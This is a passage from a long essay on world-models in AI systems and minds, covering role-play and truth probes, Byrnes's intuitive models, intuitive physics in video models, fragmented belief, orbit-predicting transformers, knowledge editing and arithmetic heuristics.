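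The probes themselves probably explain much of this. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) found that even irrelevant context can move a sentence along a truth direction. Von Klinski and colleagues identified more specific problems by building tests in which truth conflicted with other properties. In one, a model had to answer "What is 7 + 6?" in square brackets. The correct answer appeared as "(13)", which broke the instruction, and a wrong one as "[11]", which followed it. Other tests made the false answer more likely than the true one, or had the persona privately believe it. Every existing probe failed at least one of these tests.

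They then trained a new linear probe on elementary facts, including correct answers that conflicted with instructions. This probe separated true answers from false ones under role-play better than any of the earlier probes. The models' activations must therefore have contained information about what was true, even while the models were playing characters who denied it.

This doesn't fully explain the inverted readings in Gemma. The opposite-day control should have removed some of the same problems, because on opposite day the false answer follows the instruction and is usually the more likely one. Still, a probe might learn to ignore these properties on opposite day but give wrong readings because of them in a conversation about chakras. Applying the new probe to that conversation would test this. If its readings also inverted, the role would have a deeper effect on how the model represents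 the topic than the evidence from personas suggests.

### Does the model believe its role?

The evidence suggests that prompts, conversations and ordinary persona training do not make a model believe a role in the sense of replacing its own picture of the world with the character's. The model keeps its general knowledge, a suitable probe can still find the truth, and models usually abandon a persona's false beliefs when someone questions them. But while a model plays a role, it uses the role's contents to choose its answers, and some of the internal signals that normally accompany true statements accompany those contents instead.

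That is close to pretence as Nichols and Stich describe it, where the contents have the same format as beliefs but a different function. The quarantine is imperfect, though, because after the chakras conversation Gemma also became much worse at answering questions about what kind of system it was. If the robot behaved similarly, it might correctly tell the owner during the dragon game that Paris is in France, but answer incorrectly when asked whether it was a robot.

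Deeper training weakens the case for calling a model's behaviour pretence. After Open Character Training, a model defends the character's beliefs, reasons from them and denies facts that conflict with them, so it relies on them across tasks, as belief requires. But Sturgeon and colleagues kept the persona's description in the prompt during these tests. An actor might be just as consistent until the play ends, and the tests don't show whether the model would drop the character's beliefs without the description. The misaligned models had no such description. Their false claims about history come closer to beliefs than anything the ordinary personas said, because their probe scores, answers under challenge and later reasoning all changed with no role to explain the changes.

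## Intuitive models and the beliefs that contradict them

In the dragon game, the robot acts on something it doesn't believe, and it can stop when the game ends. People also have representations that conflict with their beliefs and that they can't switch off at will. The moon seems to follow someone walking at night, even if they know how far away it is.

Steven Byrnes, an AI researcher who writes about neuroscience, explains such cases in *Intuitive Self-Models*, a 2024 essay series that he has since revised. In his account, the brain constantly learns to predict its incoming data, and so builds up a huge stock of generative models, which he also calls intuitive models. When signals arrive from the eyes, the brain searches this stock for a model that fits them and was plausible beforehand. The model it settles on is how things seem to the person.

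How things seem can differ a lot from the signals the brain receives. Each eye has a blind spot where the optic nerve connects, but people don't see a hole there. As Astral Codex Ten's *Practically-A-Book Review* explains in its summary of Byrnes, the brain guesses that ordinary surroundings fill the gap, and people see that guess.

### The spinning dancer

One of Byrnes's main examples is a 2003 animation by the web designer Nobuyuki Kayahara that shows the silhouette of a dancer turning on one foot. Some people see her turn clockwise (as viewed from above) and others counterclockwise, and she may suddenly seem to change direction.

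A silhouette gives no clues about depth. When the dancer's arm moves from left to right, it could be passing in front of her body, in which case she is turning counterclockwise, or behind it, in which case she is turning clockwise. There is also a third explanation, which happens to be true: a dark shape is changing on a flat screen. We can compare the three with Bayes' rule, using made-up figures for how plausible each one is beforehand:

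| Explanation | Plausibility beforehand | Chance of producing this image | Plausibility afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A solid dancer turning clockwise | 0.495 | 1 | 0.495 |
| A solid dancer turning counterclockwise | 0.495 | 1 | 0.495 |
| A flat shape that changes in exactly this way | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |

All three explanations predict the image perfectly, so the image is not evidence for one over another. The flat shape is a worse explanation only because it was less plausible to begin with, presumably because people have seen many bodies turn and very few flat shapes that imitate one so well. An ideal reasoner would give the two solid dancers equal credence, but people see only one direction at a time. Moving the eyes or shifting attention can reverse the direction, though not for everyone. Byrnes can see the dancer turn counterclockwise only in his peripheral vision.

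### Knowing better and still seeing it

Suppose a viewer now learns that the animation is just a pattern of pixels. The plausibility of the flat shape should rise to nearly 1. The viewer will say that nothing in the picture has depth, and they won't look behind the screen for the dancer's other side. But they still see her turn. The information has changed their judgement without changing how their perception interprets the image.

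The viewer's world-model therefore contains an intuition that a solid dancer is turning and a judgement that there is no such dancer. Only the judgement is a belief, because the viewer relies on it across tasks. The intuition isn't imagery, because it comes from present input, and it isn't pretence, because the viewer doesn't choose it.

Byrnes considers such conflicts normal. He jokingly suggests that seeing only changing pixels would be a sign of a neurological problem. He also points out that anyone who was surprised by gyroscopes or Newton's first law at school must have had an intuitive model that conflicted with them, and may still have it.

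*Rooting Out Free Will Intuitions*, the last essay in the series, suggests that these models persist because they make accurate predictions, as intuitions generally must in order to last. Someone who sees a dancer turning can predict where her arm will go next, and learning that the image is flat doesn't improve that prediction. Similarly, if the moon really were following a walker, it would be in the same part of the sky after a hundred steps, which is roughly where the walker finds it.

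### Modelling one's own thinking

Byrnes argues that prediction also gives people intuitive models of their own minds. A baby who often sees cars develops a concept of a car, which helps predict how a car will look from one moment to the next. The baby's brain then learns to predict when this concept will become active, such as when a street comes into view. If the baby could only watch, the concept would be active only when something related to cars was present, so these predictions would always be about the outside world. But someone who can act may also think of cars because they feel like going for a drive. To predict those thoughts, the brain has to model what is happening inside itself.

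One result is the intuition of "wanting". If we watch someone reach for a cup of coffee, we can't predict exactly how they will move, but we can predict that they will drink it, so we see them as wanting the coffee. Byrnes thinks people apply the same idea to themselves and come to sense an inner agent whose wants have no earlier cause. He called this agent the "homunculus" in 2024 and now calls it the "Active Self".

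According to Byrnes, nothing in the brain corresponds to the Active Self, but people who accept that their decisions have physical causes still have the intuition that it exists. If they learn that a hormone from an empty stomach is making them want food, they may feel that the want is less their own. This view of the self is disputed, but as in the dancer case, a person judges one thing while another still seems true.

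A reader of the series objected that predicting one's own thoughts has no clear purpose. If the brain's goal is to predict what it will see, it makes sense to predict the thought of going for a drive, because a car will probably come into view soon. But someone who is merely anxious about cars may not see one, so it is unclear why the same algorithm would learn to predict anxious thoughts about cars.

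One reply was that these predictions don't need a separate purpose if the brain makes predictions by default. A group of neurons receives no information about whether the activity it predicts started in the senses or elsewhere in the brain. The predictions could also provide shortcuts. If thinking about screws always leads to worry after several steps, the brain can learn to go straight to the worry.

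The reply explains how a brain wired this way would come to model itself, but leaves open whether brains are wired this way. When another reader asked whether the brain's predictor receives the current thought as data, Byrnes declined to answer, partly because he didn't know the complete answer and partly because answering might help people build dangerous AI. He also presumes that many invertebrates have a reason to develop a self-model, but doesn't claim that they actually develop one.

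### Intuitive theories and alief

Developmental psychologists study similar expectations in children and often call them intuitive theories. *Towards a Computational Model of Reality*, a University of Basel course on computational models of the mind, describes intuitive physics, the understanding of other minds and self-perception as generative models based on Bayes' theorem.

The best-known example is object permanence, the expectation that things still exist when out of sight. According to *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (2026), Jean Piaget thought that children develop it gradually by acting on the world. But in 1985 Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman reported signs of it in five-month-old infants. In experiments like this, infants see a possible event and a similar impossible one, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never comes out. If the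 infants look longer at the impossible event, researchers infer that it surprised them.

An intuitive theory can also conflict with what a person believes. Byrnes notes that people intuitively see cartoon characters as wanting things, although adults know that a drawing has no desires.

In 2008 the philosopher Tamar Gendler introduced the term "alief" for a related state. Someone standing on a glass walkway above a canyon may believe it is perfectly safe but still tremble and want to get off. Gendler would say this person *alieves* they are in danger. An alief combines a representation, a feeling and a readiness to act, all automatic. An intuitive model need not involve a feeling or a readiness to act, since the dancer doesn't frighten people or make them move out of her way.

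Many psychologists explain such conflicts by dividing thought into a fast, automatic "System 1" and a slow, deliberate "System 2". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) reviews several versions of this theory and an objection from Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer. They argue that intuitive and deliberate judgements both follow rules and differ only in how complex and accessible those rules are. On that view, a conflict between intuition and judgement need not involve two kinds of thinking.

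### What would count as an intuitive model in a machine?

Byrnes describes intuitive models partly in terms of what people experience, which doesn't help us identify one in a robot. But we can look for a learned model that keeps shaping the robot's immediate responses after the robot has concluded that the model is wrong.

Suppose the robot's vision network represents the reflection of a key in a hall mirror as a second key behind the wall. The robot's planner has a record of the mirror, so it ignores the second key. If the vision network still represents that key, and the robot's arm starts to move towards the glass whenever the robot has to act quickly, the robot has both an intuitive model and a belief that contradicts it. If the second key disappears from the network's activations as soon as the robot recognises the mirror, the robot has only corrected a mistake.

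Byrnes writes about brains and brain-like systems, so any application to language models is an inference. His argument about self-models is especially hard to apply to them. A language model learning to predict other people's text is more like the baby who can only watch. It begins to act when it generates its own text, and further training on that text might lead it to model itself. But Byrnes's argument depends on the brain's predictions of its own activity, and training usually scores the words a language model produces, not its predictions of its own activations.

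### Intuitive physics in video models

Researchers have adapted the infant experiments for video models. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) tested V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2. They measured its surprise as the distance between the embedding it predicted and the one its encoder then produced. Such tests assume that a model that has captured real physics will show less surprise at possible events than at impossible ones, as *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) points out.

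The results depend heavily on the test. On IntPhys, a set of simple videos from 2019, the best-scoring V-JEPA 2 model in one comparison picked out the impossible video in 84% of pairs. But when Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025) tested models on more complex scenes in *IntPhys 2*, most did no better than chance, while people were nearly perfect. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) reports that models can partly solve many such tests using superficial cues in appearance or motion, so a high score can also be misleading.

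Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, directly tested what V-JEPA 2 predicts about a hidden object. They made pairs of videos in which a ball moves into a hidden region, where it either continues or vanishes. They checked whether the model's prediction for that region was closer to the encoder's representation of the ball or of the empty background. In one version of V-JEPA 2, the prediction was closer to the ball in 92% of scenes at first, but in none about a quarter of a second later. When the researchers also hid most of the surrounding picture, as in the model's original training, the same version's prediction stayed closer to the ball for about 1.1 seconds.

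The encoder contained much more information than the predictor used. For 3.5 seconds after a box had closed over a ball and moved away, a probe of the encoder's activations could tell with at least 91% accuracy whether the ball was inside. When Xie and Alanwar applied the same probe to the predictor's output, it detected the ball in only 2% of scenes after half a second, and in none after that. So two parts of one system can carry conflicting information about whether there is a ball in the box. This isn't yet a conflict between intuition and judgement, because nothing shows that V-JEPA 2 relies on the encoder's information as a belief.

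After 3,000 steps of training on artificial scenes of balls in boxes, the predictor's output contained the ball in every scene, and its IntPhys score rose to 93%. But training without any boxes raised the score just as much, although it didn't teach the predictor to keep track of a ball in a box. The IntPhys score is therefore poor evidence of object permanence.

The new expectation also persisted despite contrary evidence. Xie and Alanwar hid a moving ball and then showed the region empty in the last few frames. For the first 1.6 seconds of the hidden period, the predictor trained on boxes still predicted the ball in at least 65% of scenes. A version trained on real videos used the evidence, and by 0.8 seconds it predicted the ball in only 5% of scenes. The predictor trained on boxes comes closer to having a persistent intuition, although it had no separate judgement that the ball was gone.

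Models that generate video may also encode more physics than their output suggests. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) studied diffusion models, which create a video by gradually removing noise. They ran this process backwards on physically possible and impossible videos and trained linear probes on the activations to tell the two apart. For the best model, the probes classified 81% of videos correctly, compared with 50% for probes on the compressed videos that the model takes as input.

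Other researchers have found that such models generate videos that break physical laws. The main probing results come from benchmark videos, not from the models' own mistakes, so they don't show that the models represent their own videos as wrong. Esmati and colleagues also found that the layers where physics was easiest to read were not the ones that most affected the generated video. The information about physics may therefore have little effect on what the model produces.

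### Fast answers and reasoned ones

Language models offer a closer comparison, because they can answer immediately or reason in text first. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people immediately think it costs 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) suggests that a person can have both answers in mind at once, and reports that people often sense the conflict even when they give the wrong answer. It compares intuition to a language model's immediate response, and deliberation to a long written chain of reasoning.

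Some models seem to settle on a response before they write any reasoning. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on models' activations to predict whether a model would use an external tool, and in some cases the probes could predict this before the model had written a word. Editing the activations along the direction the probes had found reversed between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and the test. The model's written reasoning then often justified the new decision instead of opposing it.

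This doesn't happen on every task. A model may have a fast answer when it can recall one, but not when it has to calculate. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) found that on general knowledge questions, probes could read the final answer earlier in larger models, probably because these models had more of the answers stored. In the smallest model, with 1.5 billion weights, probe accuracy started near chance and rose sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) tested two small models on school maths problems. After the first step, they could give the correct answer to less than 5% of the problems they eventually got right.

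These experiments mostly show that a model's early state predicts its final answer, which isn't the same as an intuition that contradicts a conclusion. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) argues that a model with limited computing time has grounds to discount reasoning that contradicts a confident first answer. If so, an intuition could overrule a judgement. But its experiments focus on models without special training in reasoning. In the one reasoning model tested, probes had some success in reading the final answer, but edits had little success in changing it.

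The reasoned answer isn't always better than the intuitive one. In tests of reasoning about other minds, *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that an ordinary model simply told to think step by step could outperform models trained to reason at length.

Bertolazzi and colleagues found that models confuse truth with validity, which may be the best evidence for a lasting conflict. Written reasoning corrected most of the errors, but the internal directions for truth and validity remained just as similar. A model could therefore reach the right conclusion while still representing the two ideas in the way that seemed to cause the errors, much as a viewer can conclude that the dancer is flat and still see her turn.

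A more direct test would be to let a model work out that the ball costs 5 cents, then change the prices and require an immediate answer. The prices would need to change because *The Last Word Often Wins* found that models tend to copy an answer already in the text instead of following the reasoning that led to it. If the model could explain the trick but still gave the tempting wrong answer whenever it had to respond at once, it would have something very like an intuition that it knew to be false.

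## One world-model or many

A viewer who knows that the dancer is flat and still sees her turn has two incompatible contents at once. Whether they belong to one world-model or two depends on what makes a model "one". People who use the phrase may have any of these in mind:

- **Shared store:** every part of the system that uses a fact reads the same copy of it.
- **Consistency:** no two contents conflict.
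- **Spread:** when one content changes, the contents that depend on it change too.
- **Combination:** the system can use any two contents as premises in one inference.

A system can have a shared store, consistent records or updates that spread between its parts without having all three. Suppose a robot's only database contains Monday's note that the key is in the drawer and Tuesday's note that it is in the coat. The robot has a shared store, but its records are inconsistent. If its arm and speech system instead keep separate records that both place the key in the drawer, the records are consistent. But if the arm then finds the key on a shelf, the speech system will still send visitors to the drawer. If engineers made each system copy its changes to the other's record, updates would spread without a shared store.

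A system can still fail to combine the facts it has stored. The robot may have recorded that the key is in the coat and that the owner has worn the coat to work, yet walk to the hall because its route planner never looks up both facts together. People make the same mistake. Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, describes a friend whose television went dark in a power cut and who then went upstairs to check email on a computer. The friend knew that the computer needed electricity but didn't use that knowledge when deciding what to do.

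### Lewis's street and railway

In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), the philosopher David Lewis described a conflict in his own beliefs about Princeton. He used to think that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant within 20 degrees. Even if the two each turned 20 degrees towards the other, they would still be 50 degrees apart, so the three beliefs could not all be true.

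Lewis explained that his beliefs were broken into overlapping fragments, which he used in different situations. One fragment contained the street's direction, another contained the railway's, and both contained the belief that the two were parallel. Each fragment was consistent, and he avoided contradiction by not reasoning from both at once. When he finally combined them, he concluded that the street and the railway both ran northeast–southwest, an answer that neither fragment had contained.

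Egan argues that treating Lewis's beliefs as a single inconsistent set would not explain how someone like him acts. In Egan's version of the story, Lewis points across the street when someone on Nassau Street asks him which way is north, and along the track when someone asks him on the train. He acts sensibly on a different picture in each place, and nobody knows how a person would act on both at once. Egan therefore adopts a comparison from the philosopher Seth Yalcin, in which a person's beliefs are an atlas and the situation determines which map the person uses.

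To describe such a believer, we have to list the maps and what each one guides. Pairing each map with a place or time isn't enough, because two maps can be in use at the same moment. In an example Egan adapts from Robert Stalnaker, a chess player makes expert moves while sincerely giving his friends terrible advice. One map guides his play and another guides his advice.

This flexibility creates a problem, which Egan credits Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo with pointing out. If we can add a new map for every action, we can fit an atlas to any behaviour, and the atlas explains nothing. Suppose that whenever the robot is in the kitchen, it reaches for the drawer, directs visitors to it and plans its route around it. One "kitchen map" explains all three actions, while a separate map for each would only describe the robot's behaviour in a more complicated way.

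### Four positions

LeCun (2022) proposes the most unified arrangement in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. He suggests that people and animals have a single "world model engine" in the prefrontal cortex, which they configure for the task at hand. His proposed machine also has a single engine, which predicts what would follow from possible actions. A module called the configurator adjusts the engine's parameters and attention for each task. Because every task uses the same engine, the machine could share knowledge between tasks and reason by analogy. For example, a robot that had learned how drawers stick might expect windows to stick in the same way.

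A single engine need not produce a single consistent picture of the world, since it might make conflicting predictions when configured in different ways. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes common sense as a collection of models of the world. Whether the predictions agree would depend largely on the configurator, and VentureBeat's *Yann LeCun's vision for creating autonomous machines* reports that LeCun admitted this component was still a mystery.

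Byrnes describes a looser arrangement, in which the brain assembles most of its generative models from smaller concepts. The thought of hanging a dress in a closet combines concepts of the dress, its hanger and the closet. Normally one assembled model is active at a time, and he thinks rival models can coexist only for a fraction of a second and in a small region of the cortex. A robot that worked like this would use the same concept of the key when thinking about the drawer and the coat. If it learned that the key was bent, both thoughts could change, but nothing would force all the models it could assemble to be consistent with one another.

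Others see a collection of narrow rules, each of which works for the cases it was learned from. A 2024 LessWrong post argued that a network trained on Othello had learned "a bag of heuristics", and Nikankin and colleagues used the same phrase to describe how language models do arithmetic. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about a network that predicts the orbits of planets.

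The remaining position, the atlas, is that a system has several complete pictures of the world and the context selects which one it uses. Lewis and Egan defend it for people. Personas, the obvious candidates in language models, support this position less than they seem to. A model playing Darwin does draw on many connected beliefs, but in the role-play studies, prompts and ordinary persona training mostly changed what models said without replacing their own picture of the world.

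| Position | What different tasks share | Where conflicts can arise |
|---|---|---|
| One configurable engine | The engine and what it has learned | Between configurations |
| Pieces assembled as needed | The pieces | Between assembled models |
| Patchwork of heuristics | Little or nothing | Between any two rules |
| Several whole pictures | Whatever appears in every picture | Between pictures |

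Having many small world-models differs only in degree from having a patchwork of task-specific methods. The difference is how many different tasks each model can serve. A system could also fit different positions in different subjects. For example, it could have one good model of a flat but use a collection of separate methods for arithmetic.

### A network that predicts orbits but not forces

Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers predict where a planet would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between two bodies,

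F = G m<sub>1</sub>m<sub>2</sub> / r²

where m<sub>1</sub> and m<sub>2</sub> are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The same law applies to problems that have nothing to do with orbits. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether a network trained only to predict orbits would also arrive at Newton's picture.

A transformer with 109 million weights was trained on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with up to ten planets. The network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 bins, each with its own symbol, or token. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999.

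Vafa and colleagues then gave copies of the network small new tasks. A few examples never determine the answer for every other case, so any learner has to rely on its own assumptions for the rest. A network that already represented masses, positions and velocities should learn a new task quickly if the answer depends on these in a simple way. They call this test an "inductive bias probe", although, unlike the probes in earlier experiments, it doesn't read activations.

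They made 100 such tasks with 100 examples each. The retrained copies often gave similar answers for planets in very different states, and different answers for planets in nearly the same state. After training on the true forces at 1% of the points in our own solar system's orbits, the network also predicted the forces at the other points poorly.

To see what law the network was following, if any, the researchers trained it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of other systems. They then used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. The program returned a different formula for each of five samples of the network's predictions. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m<sub>1</sub>)), which doesn't include the distance. For comparison, they gave a very simple predictor the true masses, positions and velocities, and the program found Newton's law from its predictions every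 time.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had built a different law for each sample. The five formulas are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because all five samples came from one retrained network. If that network applied a single complicated rule throughout, and no simple formula matched its predictions, the program might still return a different formula for each sample. The comparison shows that the program can find a law when the predictions contain one, but not that each strange formula corresponds to a separate heuristic inside the network.

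They also tested three language models of the time, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received a planet's positions and ten values of the force, without being told that the values were forces, and had to fill in the rest. Most of the results were poor. The models' training had covered a great deal of physics, so their failure resembles that of Egan's friend in the power cut. They had probably learned the law but didn't apply it.

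The Othello results show more specifically what a network learns instead. Vafa and colleagues measured how well retrained networks distinguished different boards, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A transformer scored 0.63 for pairs of boards with different legal moves but only 0.46 for pairs with the same legal moves. It seems to have grouped boards partly by their legal moves, which mattered in its original task of predicting moves. But it had also learned something reusable. After retraining, it correctly identified which colour had more discs 96% of the time, compared with 75% for a network that had never trained on Othello moves.

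### Ellipses from long memory, forces from short

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure on orbits to three features of the design. The most basic was the division into bins. The network begins training with no information about which bins are neighbours, so two points very close together may look as unrelated as two on opposite sides of the Sun. Liu and colleagues examined the trained network released by Vafa and colleagues and found it had only partly learned how the bins are arranged. A linear readout of each coordinate from its token reached an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clusters. Without accurate distances, the network had little chance of finding a law that depends on r².

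Using fewer bins helps. In a simpler test with a point that moves back and forth along a line, Liu and colleagues found that

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V<sup>1.33</sup> / D<sup>1.15</sup>

where V is the number of bins and D is the number of training tokens. Halving the number of bins therefore reduces the map's error by a factor of about 2.5, and doubling the data reduces it by about 2.2.

The alternative is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that it worked less well. Liu and colleagues found that this was because small errors accumulated as the network predicted further ahead, until its planets fell into the Sun or flew away. They fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to handle imperfect inputs. With the right amount of noise, ordinary numbers gave better predictions than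 bins for every amount of data they tried.

The network still didn't represent Newton's forces accurately. The last obstacle was its long memory. Over a short time step Δt, a planet's next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the acceleration, a, caused by gravity. Two positions are therefore enough to predict the next one, provided that the network works out the acceleration. With 100 positions, it can fit an ellipse to the path so far and simply continue the curve. Liu and colleagues trained networks with both lengths of memory and used linear probes to look for forces and for the properties of ellipses:

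| Positions available | R² for forces | R² for properties of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | About 0.998 |

The network with the longer memory also predicted more accurately, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. An engineer who picked the more accurate network would therefore pick the one without Newton's law.

This weakens the case for treating the original failure as evidence of a patchwork. The network with the long memory didn't learn Newton's picture, but it appears to have had one compact model that covered every orbit in its data. A network that fails a test for one world-model may still have a different, unified one. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their method can test only for a model the researcher has specified.

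The two studies don't test the same thing, however. Liu and colleagues looked for forces in the activations and did not retrain their networks on new tasks, so we don't know whether even the "Newtonian" network would pass the test that the original network failed. Their task was also easier, because every planet orbited a sun of the same mass, whereas Vafa and colleagues varied the masses. And the equation above shows that the acceleration is nearly a weighted sum of the two known positions and the next one, so a linear probe could recover its direction from any network that predicted positions well. Recovering the strength of the force is better evidence, because no weighted sum of positions gives it.

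Liu and colleagues also did not show that the original network was fitting ellipses. It may have been a patchwork, perhaps because the bins represented positions so poorly. But a patchwork caused by one way of encoding positions would not be evidence that networks trained on prediction generally end up with patchworks.

### Does a changed fact spread?

If the owner moves the coat to the bedroom, a robot with a unified model should change its answer to "Where is the coat?", its route to the coat, and the directions it gives visitors. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), Cohen and colleagues tested whether editing one fact in a language model also updates the facts that follow from it. For example, a model edited to include the fact that Jack Depp is Johnny Depp's son should also conclude that Jack is Lily-Rose Depp's brother. The editing methods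 often failed to make these further updates, and stating the new fact in the prompt worked better.

Slocum and colleagues also had trouble getting a fact to spread to its consequences when they used AlphaEdit, but not when they implanted facts by training on documents. So the editing method can cause the failure. An edit that changes only a few weights may not change other copies of a fact or conclusions drawn from it. The success with documents is also ambiguous, because a large and varied set may state many of the consequences directly.

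*Connecting the Dots*, a 2024 paper by Treutlein and colleagues, avoids this problem. They trained a model on the distances between an unnamed city and various known cities. The model could then identify the city as Paris and answer questions about it, although no training example had identified it. Vafa and colleagues cite this work as evidence that language models can combine scattered information and use the result in other tasks. The ability was unreliable, particularly in smaller models.

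A language model can sometimes state a fact in one direction but not in reverse. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 about celebrities and their parents. It could name a celebrity's parent, as in "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?", 79% of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity child only 33% of the time. If GPT-4 had stored each family as a tree, it could have used the same record to answer both questions. Instead, it seems to have stored the relationship in a form it could usually retrieve from the child's name but often not from the parent's.

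People have a similar problem. Egan describes Lucille, who can't name the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music* but says "Yes, of course" when someone asks whether it was Gretl. The same information answers both questions, so we can't simply say that she has it or lacks it. She has one fact that she can use to answer some questions but not others, and few would conclude from this that she has two models of the von Trapp family.

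The reversal problem is also partly due to how models are trained. Models could reverse a statement in their prompt, and in 2024 Golovneva and colleagues reduced the problem by also training models on text in reversed order. A current model can also avoid the problem if it is able to look up the name. The results are still evidence against a single store of facts that a model can draw on for any question, at least for facts learned from ordinary text.

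### Arithmetic by many rules

Addition is a good test of the patchwork view because one short procedure gives every answer. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) summarises the finding by Nikankin and colleagues that individual neurons in language models respond to particular patterns, such as a result within some range, a certain remainder after division, or two identical numbers in the question. Removing the neurons involved in arithmetic badly damages a model's arithmetic but leaves many of its other abilities comparatively intact.

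Together, such rules can do more than the word "heuristic" suggests. For 47 + 36, one neuron might favour answers from 80 to 89, and another answers that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 10. Only 83 satisfies both. If a network had enough rules to cover all the ranges and remainders, it would be hard to say why they didn't amount to an algorithm.

Other researchers do describe an algorithm. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) reviews evidence that some models represent numbers on a helix and add them by a method like turning a clock hand, and that others have components that sum columns and carry digits. These studies examined different models and tasks, so both groups may be right about the cases they studied.

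Language models often don't do arithmetic the way it is taught in school. On paper, people start with the units, because each column may carry into the next. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) found that transformers learning addition mastered the leading digit first and worked down towards the units. When they learned to multiply a long number by a single digit, they again worked down from the leading digit, but also learned the units digit quickly at the same time.

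None of this limits what a model can calculate if it writes out its working or runs a program. It is also weak evidence about world-models in general, since a person may use many tricks for mental arithmetic and still have one idea of what a number is. There would be more reason to doubt that a model had a single world-model if its tricks gave incompatible answers to the same sum, depending on the phrasing, and it had no way to reconcile them.

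### One store or a common code

The robot does different things with its belief about the drawer, its image of the drawer open and its supposition about the coat. If it keeps all three in one store, it needs some record of which is which. It doesn't need three stores if it can select among contents in the same format, as the models that Steele and colleagues studied did with Anna's belief and the real cup.

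Separate stores would also work, but only if contents could pass between them. Lewis avoided trouble by never reasoning from a mixture of fragments. A robot that followed his rule strictly could not combine the supposition that the key is in the coat with its belief that the coat is in the hall, so it could not work out where the key would be. It has to use its beliefs when reasoning from the supposition, then add only a conditional conclusion to them, that if the key is in the coat, it is in the hall. Nichols and Stich's account of pretence works in the same way.

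A common code makes this exchange easy, but it isn't necessary, since the robot could translate between codes. It might store the belief about the key as something like a sentence, and generate a picture from it when it needs to plan a grasp. Translation loses or adds detail, though. The sentence "the key is in the drawer" leaves open which way the key is pointing, but a picture has to show it pointing a particular way. And no picture can express that the key is nowhere in the flat.

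If imagery is picture-like, a system with beliefs, imagery and hypotheticals will probably need more than one code. Even beliefs may not share a single code, since truth directions don't always transfer between tasks. The case for a common code is strongest for perception and imagery, where one decoder worked for both in V-JEPA 2.

For a robot that has to act, whether new information spreads and combines with what it already knows matters more than where or in what format it stores that information. Once the robot learns that the coat is in the bedroom, it should stop picturing the coat in the hall, and its plan for finding the key in the coat should lead to the bedroom. If both happen reliably, we have good reason to say that the robot has one model of the flat, even if its circuits contain several stores. If it still imagines the coat hanging in the hall and plans its next search from that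 picture, it has at least two models, one of which is out of date.

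## What makes a representation about something

If a robot still pictures a coat in its owner's hall after the owner has moved the coat to the bedroom, the picture is wrong because it is about that hall. The same picture might accurately describe a neighbour's hall. So a state can be true or false only if something determines what it is about.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) separates the question of why a state has any content at all from the question of why it has one content rather than another. A theory should answer both and allow for error, since many philosophers think that a state that could never be wrong would not represent anything.

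### Four answers

One answer is that a model is about whatever region of the world shares its structure, meaning that the relations among the model's parts match the relations among the things in that region. Craik's tide predictor resembles the sea in this way, though it looks nothing like it. When the relations match, anyone who reasons from the model will get correct results about that region.

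However, a representation can share its structure with things it isn't about. If every flat in a building has the same layout, the robot's floor plan matches all of them equally well. Resemblance also runs both ways, so London resembles a map of London, but the city isn't about the map. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) argues that the matching structure must also play the right role in the system, as it would if the robot relied on the match to find the drawer.

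One way to decide which flat the robot represents is by cause, since only one of the flats has affected its camera. Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it. Likewise, an inner state that occurs when the camera detects a key carries information about keys. On a causal account, a state is about whatever it carries this kind of information about.

In its crudest form, this account makes mistakes impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Joan, who sees a small fox and believes there is a cat. If her belief is about whatever causes beliefs of that type, it is about cats or small foxes, so it is true. Most states also have too many causes for the account to single out what they are about. Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, points out that his thought that his mother is tall was caused partly by her height, but also by his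 visiting his parents for Christmas.

The philosopher Fred Dretske's solution was to say that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, since things can fail to perform their functions. This is a form of teleosemantics, whose general argument has four steps:

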